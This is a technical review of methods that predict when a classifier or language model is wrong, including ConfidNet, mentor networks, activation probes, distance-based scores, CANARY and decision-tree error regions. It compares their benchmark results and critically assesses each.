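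The classifier gave the toy photograph from the first section probabilities of 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for fox. Its confidence is 70.5% whatever the photograph shows. TCP is also 70.5% if the photograph shows a cat, but it is low, at 25.9%, if the classifier has mistaken a dog for a cat.

True class probability (TCP) separates right from wrong predictions except in a middle range. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the prediction is right. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the prediction is wrong. Between $1/K$ and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong. With three classes, for example, a prediction with a TCP of 0.4 is right if the other two classes have 0.3 each, and wrong if one of them has 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between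 the TCP values of right and wrong predictions.

The true class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the TCP. It passes the penultimate representation through five further layers to produce a number $\hat{c}$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average of $(\hat{c} - \text{TCP})^2$ over labelled examples. In a second training stage, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's earlier layers and adjust the copy to improve the estimate, so the finished ConfidNet no longer uses exactly the same activations as the classifier. This stage raised the area under the precision-recall curve on CIFAR-100 from 0.727 to 0.737.

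| Dataset and classifier | Precision-recall area, confidence → ConfidNet | AUROC, confidence → ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 0.377 → 0.574 | 0.971 → 0.978 |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 0.351 → 0.459 | 0.986 → 0.988 |
| SVHN house numbers, small convolutional network | 0.482 → 0.507 | 0.932 → 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.454 → 0.499 | 0.915 → 0.921 |
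| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.720 → 0.737 | 0.857 → 0.863 |
| CamVid street scenes, SegNet | 0.485 → 0.505 | 0.844 → 0.850 |

ConfidNet beat plain confidence in every case, but it raised AUROC by less than 0.01 each time. The large gains in area under the precision-recall curve were on MNIST, where mistakes are rare and moving a few of them to the top of the ranking changes the area a lot.

The TCP target accounts for less than half of the improvement on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet scored 0.499 when trained on TCP and 0.480 when trained on right-or-wrong labels, compared with 0.454 for confidence. Corbière and colleagues think TCP helps because it gives more detail about each example, which matters when there are few mistakes to learn from. They did not compare ConfidNet with a model trained on all the logits, so it is unclear whether the improvement required the representation.

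### Mentor networks

Another approach trains a separate network to predict the classifier's mistakes from the image instead of from the classifier's activations. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2024) calls this network a mentor and the classifier its mentee. The mentor starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, then learns to imitate the mentee's class probabilities and, at the same time, to predict whether the mentee is right. Dropping the imitation task lowered mentors' accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.9% to 59.3%.

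Han and Zhang trained the mentors on 70% of the images in each dataset's standard evaluation set and tested them on the other 30%. They used ordinary images, images with mild corruptions such as blur, and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Mentors trained on adversarial images did best on average across all three kinds. Han and Zhang suggest that slightly altered images are close to the mentee's decision boundary and so help the mentor learn where that boundary is.

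The final model, SuperMentor, is a vision transformer trained only on images from one type of attack. The table compares it on ImageNet with a rule that counts every prediction with confidence above 0.7 as correct. Each figure averages the accuracy on the mentee's correct predictions and the accuracy on its mistakes, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Test images | ResNet-50 mentee: confidence | ResNet-50 mentee: SuperMentor | ViT mentee: confidence | ViT mentee: SuperMentor |
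|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 70.9% |
| Corrupted, mean of four types | 73.2% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| Adversarial, mean of four attacks | 56.1% | 71.6% | 49.1% | 74.0% |
| Reported overall average | 65.1% | 70.4% | 63.1% | 70.0% |

SuperMentor does better overall only because of the adversarial images. The reported overall averages match a calculation in which each corruption and each attack counts three times, once for each strength, while ordinary images count once and so get only 1/25 of the weight. For ordinary mistakes, plain confidence is clearly better and needs no second network. The adversarial result is still useful, because an attack can push an image so far into the wrong class that confidence is no better than guessing. SuperMentor had the advantage of training on one of the four attacks, but it also did well on two others.

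On ordinary microscope images of colorectal tissue, SuperMentor scored 88.5%, against 72.5% for the confidence rule. This gap may overstate SuperMentor's advantage, because Han and Zhang did not test confidence thresholds above 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 had improved the confidence rule's score from 53.0% to 62.8% to 72.5%.

Mentors trained on one mentee's mistakes predicted the other mentee's mistakes nearly as well, although one mentee was a convolutional network and the other a transformer. This suggests that mentors largely learn which images are hard for any network. A probe on the classifier's own activations could be learning the same thing.

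### LogitDynamics

In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) returned to the idea of a classifier at every layer and compared it with several simpler methods on the same data. The base classifier was a frozen ViT-Large vision transformer. They attached a linear classifier, or head, to each of its last $L$ layers and trained the heads to predict the correct class. Together with the base classifier's own output, the heads give $L+1$ sets of logits for each image.

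From each of the $L+1$ sets, LogitDynamics takes the logit of the class that the classifier finally predicts and the $K$ highest logits among the other classes, which gives $(L+1)(K+1)$ numbers. It adds seven statistics that describe how the leading classes change from layer to layer. For example, if $L$ is 4, the top class in the five sets might be fox, dog, cat, cat, cat.

| Statistic | What it measures | Value in the example |
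|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Share of steps at which the top class changes | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Unique top classes | Number of classes that ever come first | 3 |
| Mode frequency | Share of sets led by the most common top class | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Entropy | How evenly first place is spread over classes | 0.95 |
| Commitment depth | How late the final top class takes the lead for good, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
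| Unique top-$K$ classes | Number of classes that ever enter the top $K$ | Depends on the other logits |
| Weighted Jaccard similarity | Overlap of the top-$K$ classes in neighbouring sets, weighted by probability | Depends on the other logits |

A linear model then uses all these features to predict whether the final answer is wrong. Correct predictions are expected to settle on a class early, while mistakes are expected to remain unsettled into the last layers more often.

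Beigelman and Freiman used the validation sets of ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and set aside 15% of each for testing. They used 80% of the rest to train the heads and 20% for the error predictor, or 30% for CIFAR-100, where the classifier makes few mistakes. They used a quarter of the error predictor's share to choose settings, including $L$ and $K$. By these proportions, the error predictor trained on about 1,300 mistakes for ImageNet, 2,100 for Places365 and only 130 for CIFAR-100.

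The table gives the precision-recall area for mistakes.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (error rate) | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Highest logit | 0.540 | 0.368 | 0.697 |
| Entropy | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Margin | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Energy score | 0.417 | 0.358 | 0.654 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
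| ACT-ViT | 0.539 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Linear model on the top logits | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

The linear probe on raw activations did worse than entropy on all three datasets, although entropy needs no training. The activations still contain information about mistakes, because the final representation determines the logits, and a linear model given the top logits in sorted order did much better than the probe. Sorting removes the difficulty described above because the first number always belongs to the predicted class. The probe's inputs have no such ordering, and it has about 1,000 weights to fit for ViT-Large, so the 130 CIFAR-100 mistakes were far too few. ACT-ViT, a more flexible model that Beigelman and Freiman adapted from work on language models, uses the activations of many layers and image patches at once, but it did no better than the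 linear probe.

LogitDynamics beat the model on the top logits by 0.036 on ImageNet and lost to it by 0.005 on Places365. On CIFAR-100 it beat the next best method, the margin, by 0.023, but the test set had only about 100 mistakes, so that lead could be due to chance. The ImageNet gain is the best evidence in this comparison that earlier layers add information beyond the final logits. But the heads learned from the true classes of about 34,000 held-out ImageNet photographs, which the model on the top logits never used. Part of the gain may come from these extra labels, as with the meta-model by Chen and colleagues.

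Beigelman and Freiman also trained each error predictor on one dataset and tested it on the others. The linear probe and ACT-ViT fell far behind LogitDynamics, while the model trained on the top logits trailed it by much less. A large gap between the first and second logit means much the same thing in any classifier, but a direction in the activations that signals a mistake on one set of classes may not signal one on another.

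Adding the seven statistics lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.011 on average when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and raised it by 0.016 when they came from different datasets. These transfer tests were easier than deployment on new data because Beigelman and Freiman trained new heads on labelled images from the target dataset and rescaled the features to match it. Only the final linear model was trained on a different dataset.

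### Language models: answers as predictions

Researchers have tested the same kind of probe on language models, where a prediction is a written answer and its confidence usually comes from the probabilities of its tokens (words or word pieces). In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, arithmetic and film reviews.

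The probe's performance depended heavily on which token's activations it read. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the whole response had an AUROC of 0.71, while one on the last token of the exact answer had 0.85. The best score based on output probabilities or logits had 0.75. For Llama 3-8b-instruct, the probe's lead was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

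Transfer was much weaker. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most of the results were above 0.5, but that was almost guaranteed because they took the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, which counts a probe with a reversed ranking as informative. The transferred probes rarely beat the best logit-based score, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

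They also tested whether probes could identify different kinds of mistake. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and grouped the questions by how the answers varied. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was 0.59–0.67. Repeating one wrong answer is the closest equivalent here to a high-confidence mistake, so the lower AUROC suggests that such mistakes are harder to detect from the activations. The comparison is loose, because the probe had to separate each group from all the others, including questions the model usually got right.

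### Before the first word of the answer

A probe can also read the activations after the model has processed a question and before it has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The difference $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$ gives a direction, and a new question with activations $h$ gets the score

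$$s(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Because the method only needs two averages, it works with little data. About 160 trivia questions gave solid results, and 2,560 were as good as the full set of more than 48,000.

The main baseline was a separate model that learned to predict which questions the language model would get wrong, using only an embedding of the question from an unrelated network. The language models also stated their confidence as a percentage. The probe and the baseline were trained only on trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six language models.

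| Test questions | Probe | Question-only baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

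On new trivia questions, the question-only baseline beat the probe for five of the six models. Much of what the probe learned there may therefore have been how to recognize hard questions, which doesn't require access to the model. On most of the other datasets, the baseline's performance fell far more than the probe's, so the activations seem to contain information about the model's own knowledge that carries over to new subjects.

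The signal for mistakes on trivia did not carry over to GSM8K, a set of math word problems that need several steps of reasoning. Probes trained on GSM8K itself predicted mistakes there reasonably well, so the activations contain a usable signal for these problems, but it lies in a different direction from the one for trivia. This fits the finding by Orgad and colleagues that transfer depends on the skill a task requires.

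### Eleven features of the text

When a language model reasons at length before answering, the text of its reasoning may reveal that something went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested how much a probe adds to what the text alone reveals. They used 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probe was a small transformer that took the activations of two layers at each step of a solution as input and predicted whether the final answer would be right. No problem appeared in both the training and the test data.

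The competing model used gradient boosting on eleven features of the text, without any activations. These features included the frequency of checking and backtracking in the solution, the position of the final answer, and the number and length of sentences. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that the probe's AUROC would have to be 0.05 higher than the competing model's for the probe to count as using information from the activations.

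| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Boosted trees on eleven text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.755 | 0.738 |

The probe beat the baseline by a little under 0.04 on both models, too much to be chance but less than the required margin, which is itself a convention. The probe would have passed the test easily against logistic regression on the same features, so the outcome depended on the choice of baseline model. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised their AUROC by 0.034–0.041, so the probe contributed information that these features lacked, though a stronger model of the text might have supplied it too.

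The probe was much better at catching wrong solutions when the model could still have reached the right answer throughout. Subhnil and colleagues restarted wrong solutions several times from each of a number of intermediate steps. In some solutions, the model could still reach the right answer from every step they tested. In others, it could do so at first but not after a certain step. The probe for the 8B model rated 47% of the first group and 81% of the second as at least 50% likely to be right.

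That pattern depends on how the probe is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same activations, using the measured chance of recovery as the target for wrong solutions. It scored solutions that had become unrecoverable lower than those that had not, the reverse of the first probe's ranking. The two probes also differed in other training details, so the new target may not be the only reason for the reversal.

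## Distance from familiar examples in representation space

Distance methods learn from correct predictions, which a good classifier makes far more often than the mistakes used by most of the error predictors in the previous section. They store the representations of correctly classified examples and treat a new prediction as suspect if its representation is unlike those stored for the predicted class. The density scores described earlier, which sort suspect predictions by cause, use the same idea.

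### Three measures of distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation $h$ lies from the centre of a class. It counts a step as longer in directions where members of a class differ little from one another. Let $\mu_c$ be the average representation of the training examples in class $c$, and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how examples spread around their class averages. The squared distance is

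$$D_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A point two units from the centre has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the first feature and 16 if it lies along the second.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the smallest $D_c$ over all classes as a suspicion score to detect foreign inputs and images altered by an attacker. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the score separated test photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for plain confidence. But the score uses the nearest class even when the network predicts a different one, so a photograph that the network calls a cat counts as perfectly familiar if it lies at the centre of the dogs. *A Systematic Analysis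 of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a later variant, Mahalanobis++, which first scales every representation to length one so that the size of the activations does not affect the score.

The k-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, $h_{(k)}$:

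$$d_k(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

A class-conditioned version searches only the examples of one class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies both versions to the logits, but both work for any layer.

The Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compares two distances. With $\hat{c}$ for the predicted class and $H_c$ for the stored examples of class $c$,

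$$\xi(h) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat{c}} d(h, H_c)}{d(h, H_{\hat{c}})}$$

where $d(h, H_c)$ is the distance to the closest example in $H_c$. A score below 1 means that the closest stored example belongs to a class other than the predicted one.

The toy photograph from the first section has the representation (2, 1) and the prediction "cat". Suppose the closest training cat is at (3.5, 1), the closest fox is at (2, 2), and all dogs are farther away. The distances are 1.5 to the cat and 1 to the fox, so the Trust Score is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the prediction is suspect. If another training cat were at (2, 0.5), the score would be 1/0.5, or 2.

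A single stray example can distort this ratio. A photograph wrongly labelled "fox" at (2, 0.9) would lower the score from 0.67 to 0.07. Jiang and colleagues therefore discard a chosen share of each class before computing the distances, starting with those in the sparsest regions.

An earlier score by Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, also compares classes. Each of the $k$ nearest training examples gets a weight of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance, and the score is the predicted class's share of the total weight. With only the cat at distance 1.5 and the fox at distance 1, that share is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.37), or 38%. Mandelbaum and Weinshall say that the score works best with a change in training, such as an extra penalty that pulls images of the same class together. That limits its use on a classifier that is already trained.

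Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high Trust Score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. This is slightly different from predicting errors. Even the best possible classifier is often wrong where two classes overlap, so a prediction that agrees with it may still be wrong.

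Jiang and colleagues found that the Trust Score identified mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence on five small datasets, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as they trained a network for longer and its accuracy rose. The score brought little or no improvement for image networks, and they call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Computing the score from a different layer made little difference.

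### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A photograph of a cat in strange lighting may lie far from every training example but still be closer to the cats than to the dogs. Another photograph may lie where cats and dogs overlap, with many close neighbours from both classes. A plain distance score ranks the first photograph as more likely to be misclassified, while confidence ranks the second higher. The confidence ranking is usually correct for such pairs, because most ordinary mistakes occur where classes overlap.

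Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular methods for detecting foreign inputs lowered confidence in correct predictions on ordinary inputs, which made those predictions harder to distinguish from mistakes. The two tasks also have different ideal rankings, since a detector of foreign inputs should rank an input by how common it is among ordinary inputs compared with foreign ones, whereas an error predictor should rank it by the chance that the predicted class is right.

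Shin and Kim made a direct comparison on shifted versions of ImageNet. They used 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths each (ImageNet-C), natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), and drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R). All the images belong to classes the networks were trained on. The table gives the mean AUROC for mistakes over these 77 conditions.

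| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |

The Trust Score is the only distance score in the table that takes the predicted class into account. It does better than the other distance scores on all three networks, but worse than confidence. The Mahalanobis distance does worse than guessing on ViT-B/16, yet it reaches 0.800 with the same network on ObjectNet, a separate set of everyday photographs. A difference in how the scores were computed may partly explain this large gap.

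Whether the nearest-neighbour distance beats plain confidence also depends on the choice of foreign images. Li and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 test photographs with foreign images and counted every accepted foreign image as an error. When the foreign images resembled the training data, confidence had an AURC of 0.203 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.221, where lower is better. When they were very different, such as handwritten digits, the distance did better, with 0.347 against 0.368 for confidence. The Mahalanobis distance was clearly worse than confidence in both tests.

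Rounding can give distance scores an undeserved advantage over softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax at 64-bit precision when using it to rank predictions, because at lower precision many very confident predictions round to the same value and can no longer be ranked by confidence.

Gogulapati found that adding a distance score to confidence and entropy made error prediction worse for the CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.923. The score was an image's distance to the average of about 90 correctly classified images of the predicted class, after each of the 512 features was rescaled to the same spread. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.822. A logistic regression on confidence and entropy reached 0.924, but adding the distance lowered this to 0.881.

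New information should not make an ideal combination worse, so the fit is probably at fault. The regression's training data contained only 76 mistakes, and the fit maximised the likelihood of the right-or-wrong labels rather than the quality of the ranking. The regression also gave the distance the same weight for every prediction, so an unusual but clearly recognisable image would lose rank even if the classifier's confidence was justified.

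The combination that included the distance also did worse than entropy alone in a practical test. Gogulapati chose thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with a statistical guarantee based on 1,000 labelled images. Entropy alone accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the combination accepted 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, the combination could not guarantee the 5% limit at any threshold. These results come from one training run of one network.

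### How CANARY combines distance with confidence

CANARY, Shin and Kim's detector, relies mainly on confidence and uses a distance to adjust it. It works on a frozen classifier in four steps.

The first step removes the directions in which representations vary most. Shin and Kim take the correctly classified training images, compute their average representation $\mu$, and find the 512 principal components, the independent directions of greatest variation. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the residual is what remains of a representation without them:

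$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(h(x) - \mu)$$

For ViT-B/16, this leaves the 256 low-variation dimensions, out of 768, that Shin and Kim expect the confidence to reflect least.

The second step measures how familiar a new image is within its predicted class. CANARY computes the distance $d(x)$ from the image's residual to the 100th nearest stored residual among correctly classified training images of that class.

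The third step puts distance and confidence on the same scale. CANARY converts an image's distance to $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, so an $s_r$ of 0.02 means the image is more unusual than 98% of them. It converts the image's confidence to $s_m$, the share of correctly classified validation images whose confidence is no higher. A low value of either score makes the classification suspect.

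The last step combines the two with a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w) \ln s_r(x)$$

A lower result means the prediction is more suspect. Shin and Kim choose the $w$ that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images. CANARY therefore needs labelled mistakes only to set this one number, which greatly reduces the risk of a bad fit like the one in Gogulapati's regression. It also needs little storage and computation. The stored residuals for ImageNet take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring an image takes about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card.

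### What the distance adds once confidence is known

Shin and Kim arrived at this design through a factorial study, in which they separately varied the directions to keep, the distance measure, and the reference group (the whole training set or only the predicted class). On ordinary validation images, with ViT-B/16 and the distance score alone, using the predicted class raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, while the choice of directions changed it by 2.1 points and the distance measure by 1.5. The advantage of using the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points on every network once they added confidence.

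The Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance shows how this can happen. Suppose that the representations of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and that all classes are equally common. The probability of class $c$ is then proportional to $e^{-D_c/2}$, which is a softmax with logits $-D_c/2$. The margin between two classes is half the difference between their squared distances:

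$$z_i - z_j = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_j - D_i)$$

An image with a squared distance of 2 to the cats and 6 to the dogs has a margin of 2 and, with only these two classes, a confidence of 88%. An image with squared distances of 102 and 106 has the same margin and confidence. In this model, a score that compares the two distances therefore adds no information beyond the confidence. The only new information is the extra 100, which measures how far the image is from both classes and may reflect only strange lighting.

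Conditioning the distance on the predicted class still seems worthwhile for unusual photographs. On ImageNet-A, this improved on confidence for every network, while the distance to the whole training set helped less and made the ranking worse on ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim also found that classes with more widely scattered residuals tended to have higher error rates (rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64).

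The other two choices mattered less. A Gaussian model with a separate covariance for each class matched the nearest-neighbour distance on ViT-B/16, with AUROCs of 0.748 and 0.747, but did worse on networks whose residuals had more extreme values, such as Swin-B (0.740 against 0.760). Replacing principal components with features from two kinds of autoencoder, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild their input, changed the AUROC by at most 0.2 points.

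The weakest part of the argument is the case for removing the principal components. Shin and Kim claim that a distance score repeats the confidence unless it discards those directions. But when they varied the share of discarded dimensions from zero to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On Swin-B, it changed by less than 0.001 between discarding nothing and discarding 512 dimensions, although CANARY's total gain over confidence on that network was 0.0079. Nearly all of that gain must therefore be available without discarding anything. Shin and Kim explain that the combination ignores the redundant directions anyway, in which case removing them mainly saves storage.

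The study also does not establish that the gain requires the representation, because Shin and Kim compared CANARY with several fixed formulas based on the logits but not with a model trained on all the logits.

### Small gains, almost no losses

The 385 tests mentioned earlier compare CANARY with plain confidence on five networks, each under the 77 shifted conditions. Besides the 382 successes by excess AURC, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 379 tests by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002. The average gains were small:

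| Network | AUROC of confidence on ordinary images | Weight of confidence, $w$ | Mean AUROC under shift, confidence → CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 → 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 → 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 → 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 → 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 → 0.8406 |

Out of 10,000 pairs, each with one mistake and one correct prediction, CANARY ranks about eight more correctly than confidence does on ViT-B/16, and 88 more on EfficientNet-B4. The count of 382 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because 375 of the 385 comparisons use artificially corrupted copies of the same ImageNet photographs and so are far from independent.

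The gains were larger on ImageNet-R, where the AUROC for EfficientNet-B4 rose from 0.813 to 0.841. But fDBD, a score based on the distance to the decision boundaries, beat CANARY there on all five networks, reaching 0.856 on ViT-B/16 against CANARY's 0.829. On ObjectNet, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance beat CANARY on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. Both scores did much worse than confidence in other conditions, by up to 0.066 for fDBD and 0.438 for the Mahalanobis variant. CANARY's main advantage is that it almost never does worse than confidence, which matters when the kind of shift is not known in advance.

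The gains in the table are larger for networks whose confidence ranks ordinary mistakes less well. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law. It is partly arithmetic, because a second score can only correct pairs that confidence ranks wrongly, and there are fewer of these when confidence ranks well. The weight adds to the effect. The best $w$ on validation images is lower when confidence is weaker, so the distance has more influence.

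The two versions of ViT-B/16 mentioned earlier, which share an architecture and initial training, support this explanation. The version that gained more from CANARY was slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but its confidence ranked mistakes less well. On ObjectNet it gained 1.04 percentage points of AUROC, while the other version gained almost nothing.

CANARY needs both room for improvement and a distance that carries information about the mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the confidence of ResNet-50 had an AUROC of only 0.554, which left plenty of room for improvement, but CANARY raised it to just 0.556. On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, the residual distance alone had an AUROC of 0.55–0.57, compared with about 0.75 on ViT-B/16, and CANARY's average gains were 0.004 and 0.001. Shin and Kim describe the law as a pattern in the networks they tested, without a mathematical derivation.

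### Confident mistakes that look typical

Shin and Kim present CANARY as a way to catch confident failures, but all their results cover predictions at every confidence level. Excess AURC gives extra weight to confident mistakes, and CANARY lowered it by 11% on EfficientNet-B4 and by less than 1% on ViT-B/16. This is only indirect evidence that CANARY catches confident failures, because reordering less confident predictions can also lower excess AURC.

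The formula for $S$ shows how much CANARY could do about a confident mistake. Take a prediction that is more confident than 99% of correct validation predictions ($s_m$ = 0.99) but has a residual more unusual than 99.9% of theirs ($s_r$ = 0.001). With the ViT-B/16 weight of 0.95, the result is

$$0.95 \ln 0.99 + 0.05 \ln 0.001 = -0.355$$

A prediction with an average residual ($s_r$ = 0.5) gets the same result as the mistake if it is more confident than 71% of correct predictions, so a system that accepts most predictions would accept both. With EfficientNet-B4's weight of 0.70, the mistake would rank equal to a prediction with an average residual that is more confident than only 7% of correct ones, so the system might well send it to a person. On ViT-B/16, an unusual residual can therefore rarely outweigh very high confidence. The exception is an image whose residual is larger than that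 of every correctly classified validation image, because the formula then takes the logarithm of zero and ranks the prediction last.

The score cannot detect a mistake that looks typical of the wrong class, however its two parts are weighted. For example, if the representation of a fox lies among those of correctly classified dogs, the network confidently predicts "dog" and the nearest stored dogs are close, so both parts of the score indicate a safe prediction. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit and suggest adding information from outside the representation, such as simple measurements of the image. They expect such mistakes to be only part of the errors under natural shift, but they do not measure their share.

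### Error rates by region

Mistakes on typical-looking images may still be predictable if the classifier has made mistakes in the same region of representation space before, as in the earlier example of a region with 40 mistakes in 100 predictions. A new image in such a region is suspect even if it looks familiar, but finding the region requires labelled mistakes again.

Bonnier (2025), in *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, does this with a method called EDIP (Error Detection with Informative Partition). EDIP marks each validation example as right or wrong and fits a decision tree to the representations. The tree splits the examples repeatedly, each time choosing a feature and a cut-off that best separate mistakes from correct predictions. The final groups, or leaves, are the regions. For a new input, the estimated chance of error is the share of mistakes in its leaf $\lambda(h)$:

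$$\hat{e}(h) = \frac{1}{|\lambda(h)|} \sum_{i \in \lambda(h)} e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if validation example $i$ was misclassified. A leaf with seven mistakes among ten examples gives an estimate of 70%.

In the experiments, Bonnier averaged the estimates of many such trees, a method known as a random forest. The trees used the classifier's output probabilities as well as its representation. The forest had the default settings of a popular software package, under which each tree normally keeps splitting until every leaf contains only mistakes or only correct predictions. A leaf may then hold a single example, and the forest's estimate is the share of trees that predict a mistake.

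The classifiers combined text with either a table of facts or an image. Bonnier tested four network designs on each of six datasets with tables and two designs on the food photographs. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the designs.

| Dataset | Plain confidence | Nearest-neighbour distance | Forest on output only | EDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb listings | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.624 | 0.640 |
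| Clothing reviews | 0.750 | 0.666 | 0.725 | 0.766 |
| Kickstarter projects | 0.854 | 0.563 | 0.769 | 0.874 |
| Pet adoptions | 0.571 | 0.496 | 0.545 | 0.598 |
| Wine reviews, 10 grapes | 0.861 | 0.714 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
| Wine reviews, 100 grapes | 0.867 | 0.677 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Food photographs with text | 0.903 | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.903 |

EDIP did better than plain confidence in 21 of the 26 pairings of dataset and design, and its average advantage across all 26 was 0.014. The nearest-neighbour distance, which does not use the predicted class, did worse than confidence in every pairing.

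The forest trained on output alone is close to the right control for testing whether the representation helps, because it had the same training examples and the same kind of model as EDIP. Adding the representation raised its AUROC by 0.035 on average. But the output-only forest did worse than plain confidence in 19 of the 26 pairings, so it used even the output poorly. Trees that keep splitting until they fit every example tend to learn noise, and a smoother model of the output might have reduced the difference. The gain of 0.014 over plain confidence is therefore the safer estimate of the representation's contribution, though even that gain may come partly from the labelled mistakes.

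*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) also combines an input's neighbours with the classifier's output, in a method called NeighborAgg. In a test on credit-card defaults, the method generally lowered confidence in the predictions for misclassified customers. The reduction was largest for customers with many close neighbours in their true class, because those neighbours gave the clearest evidence against the prediction. A confident mistake that lies among examples of the wrong class has few close neighbours in its true class.

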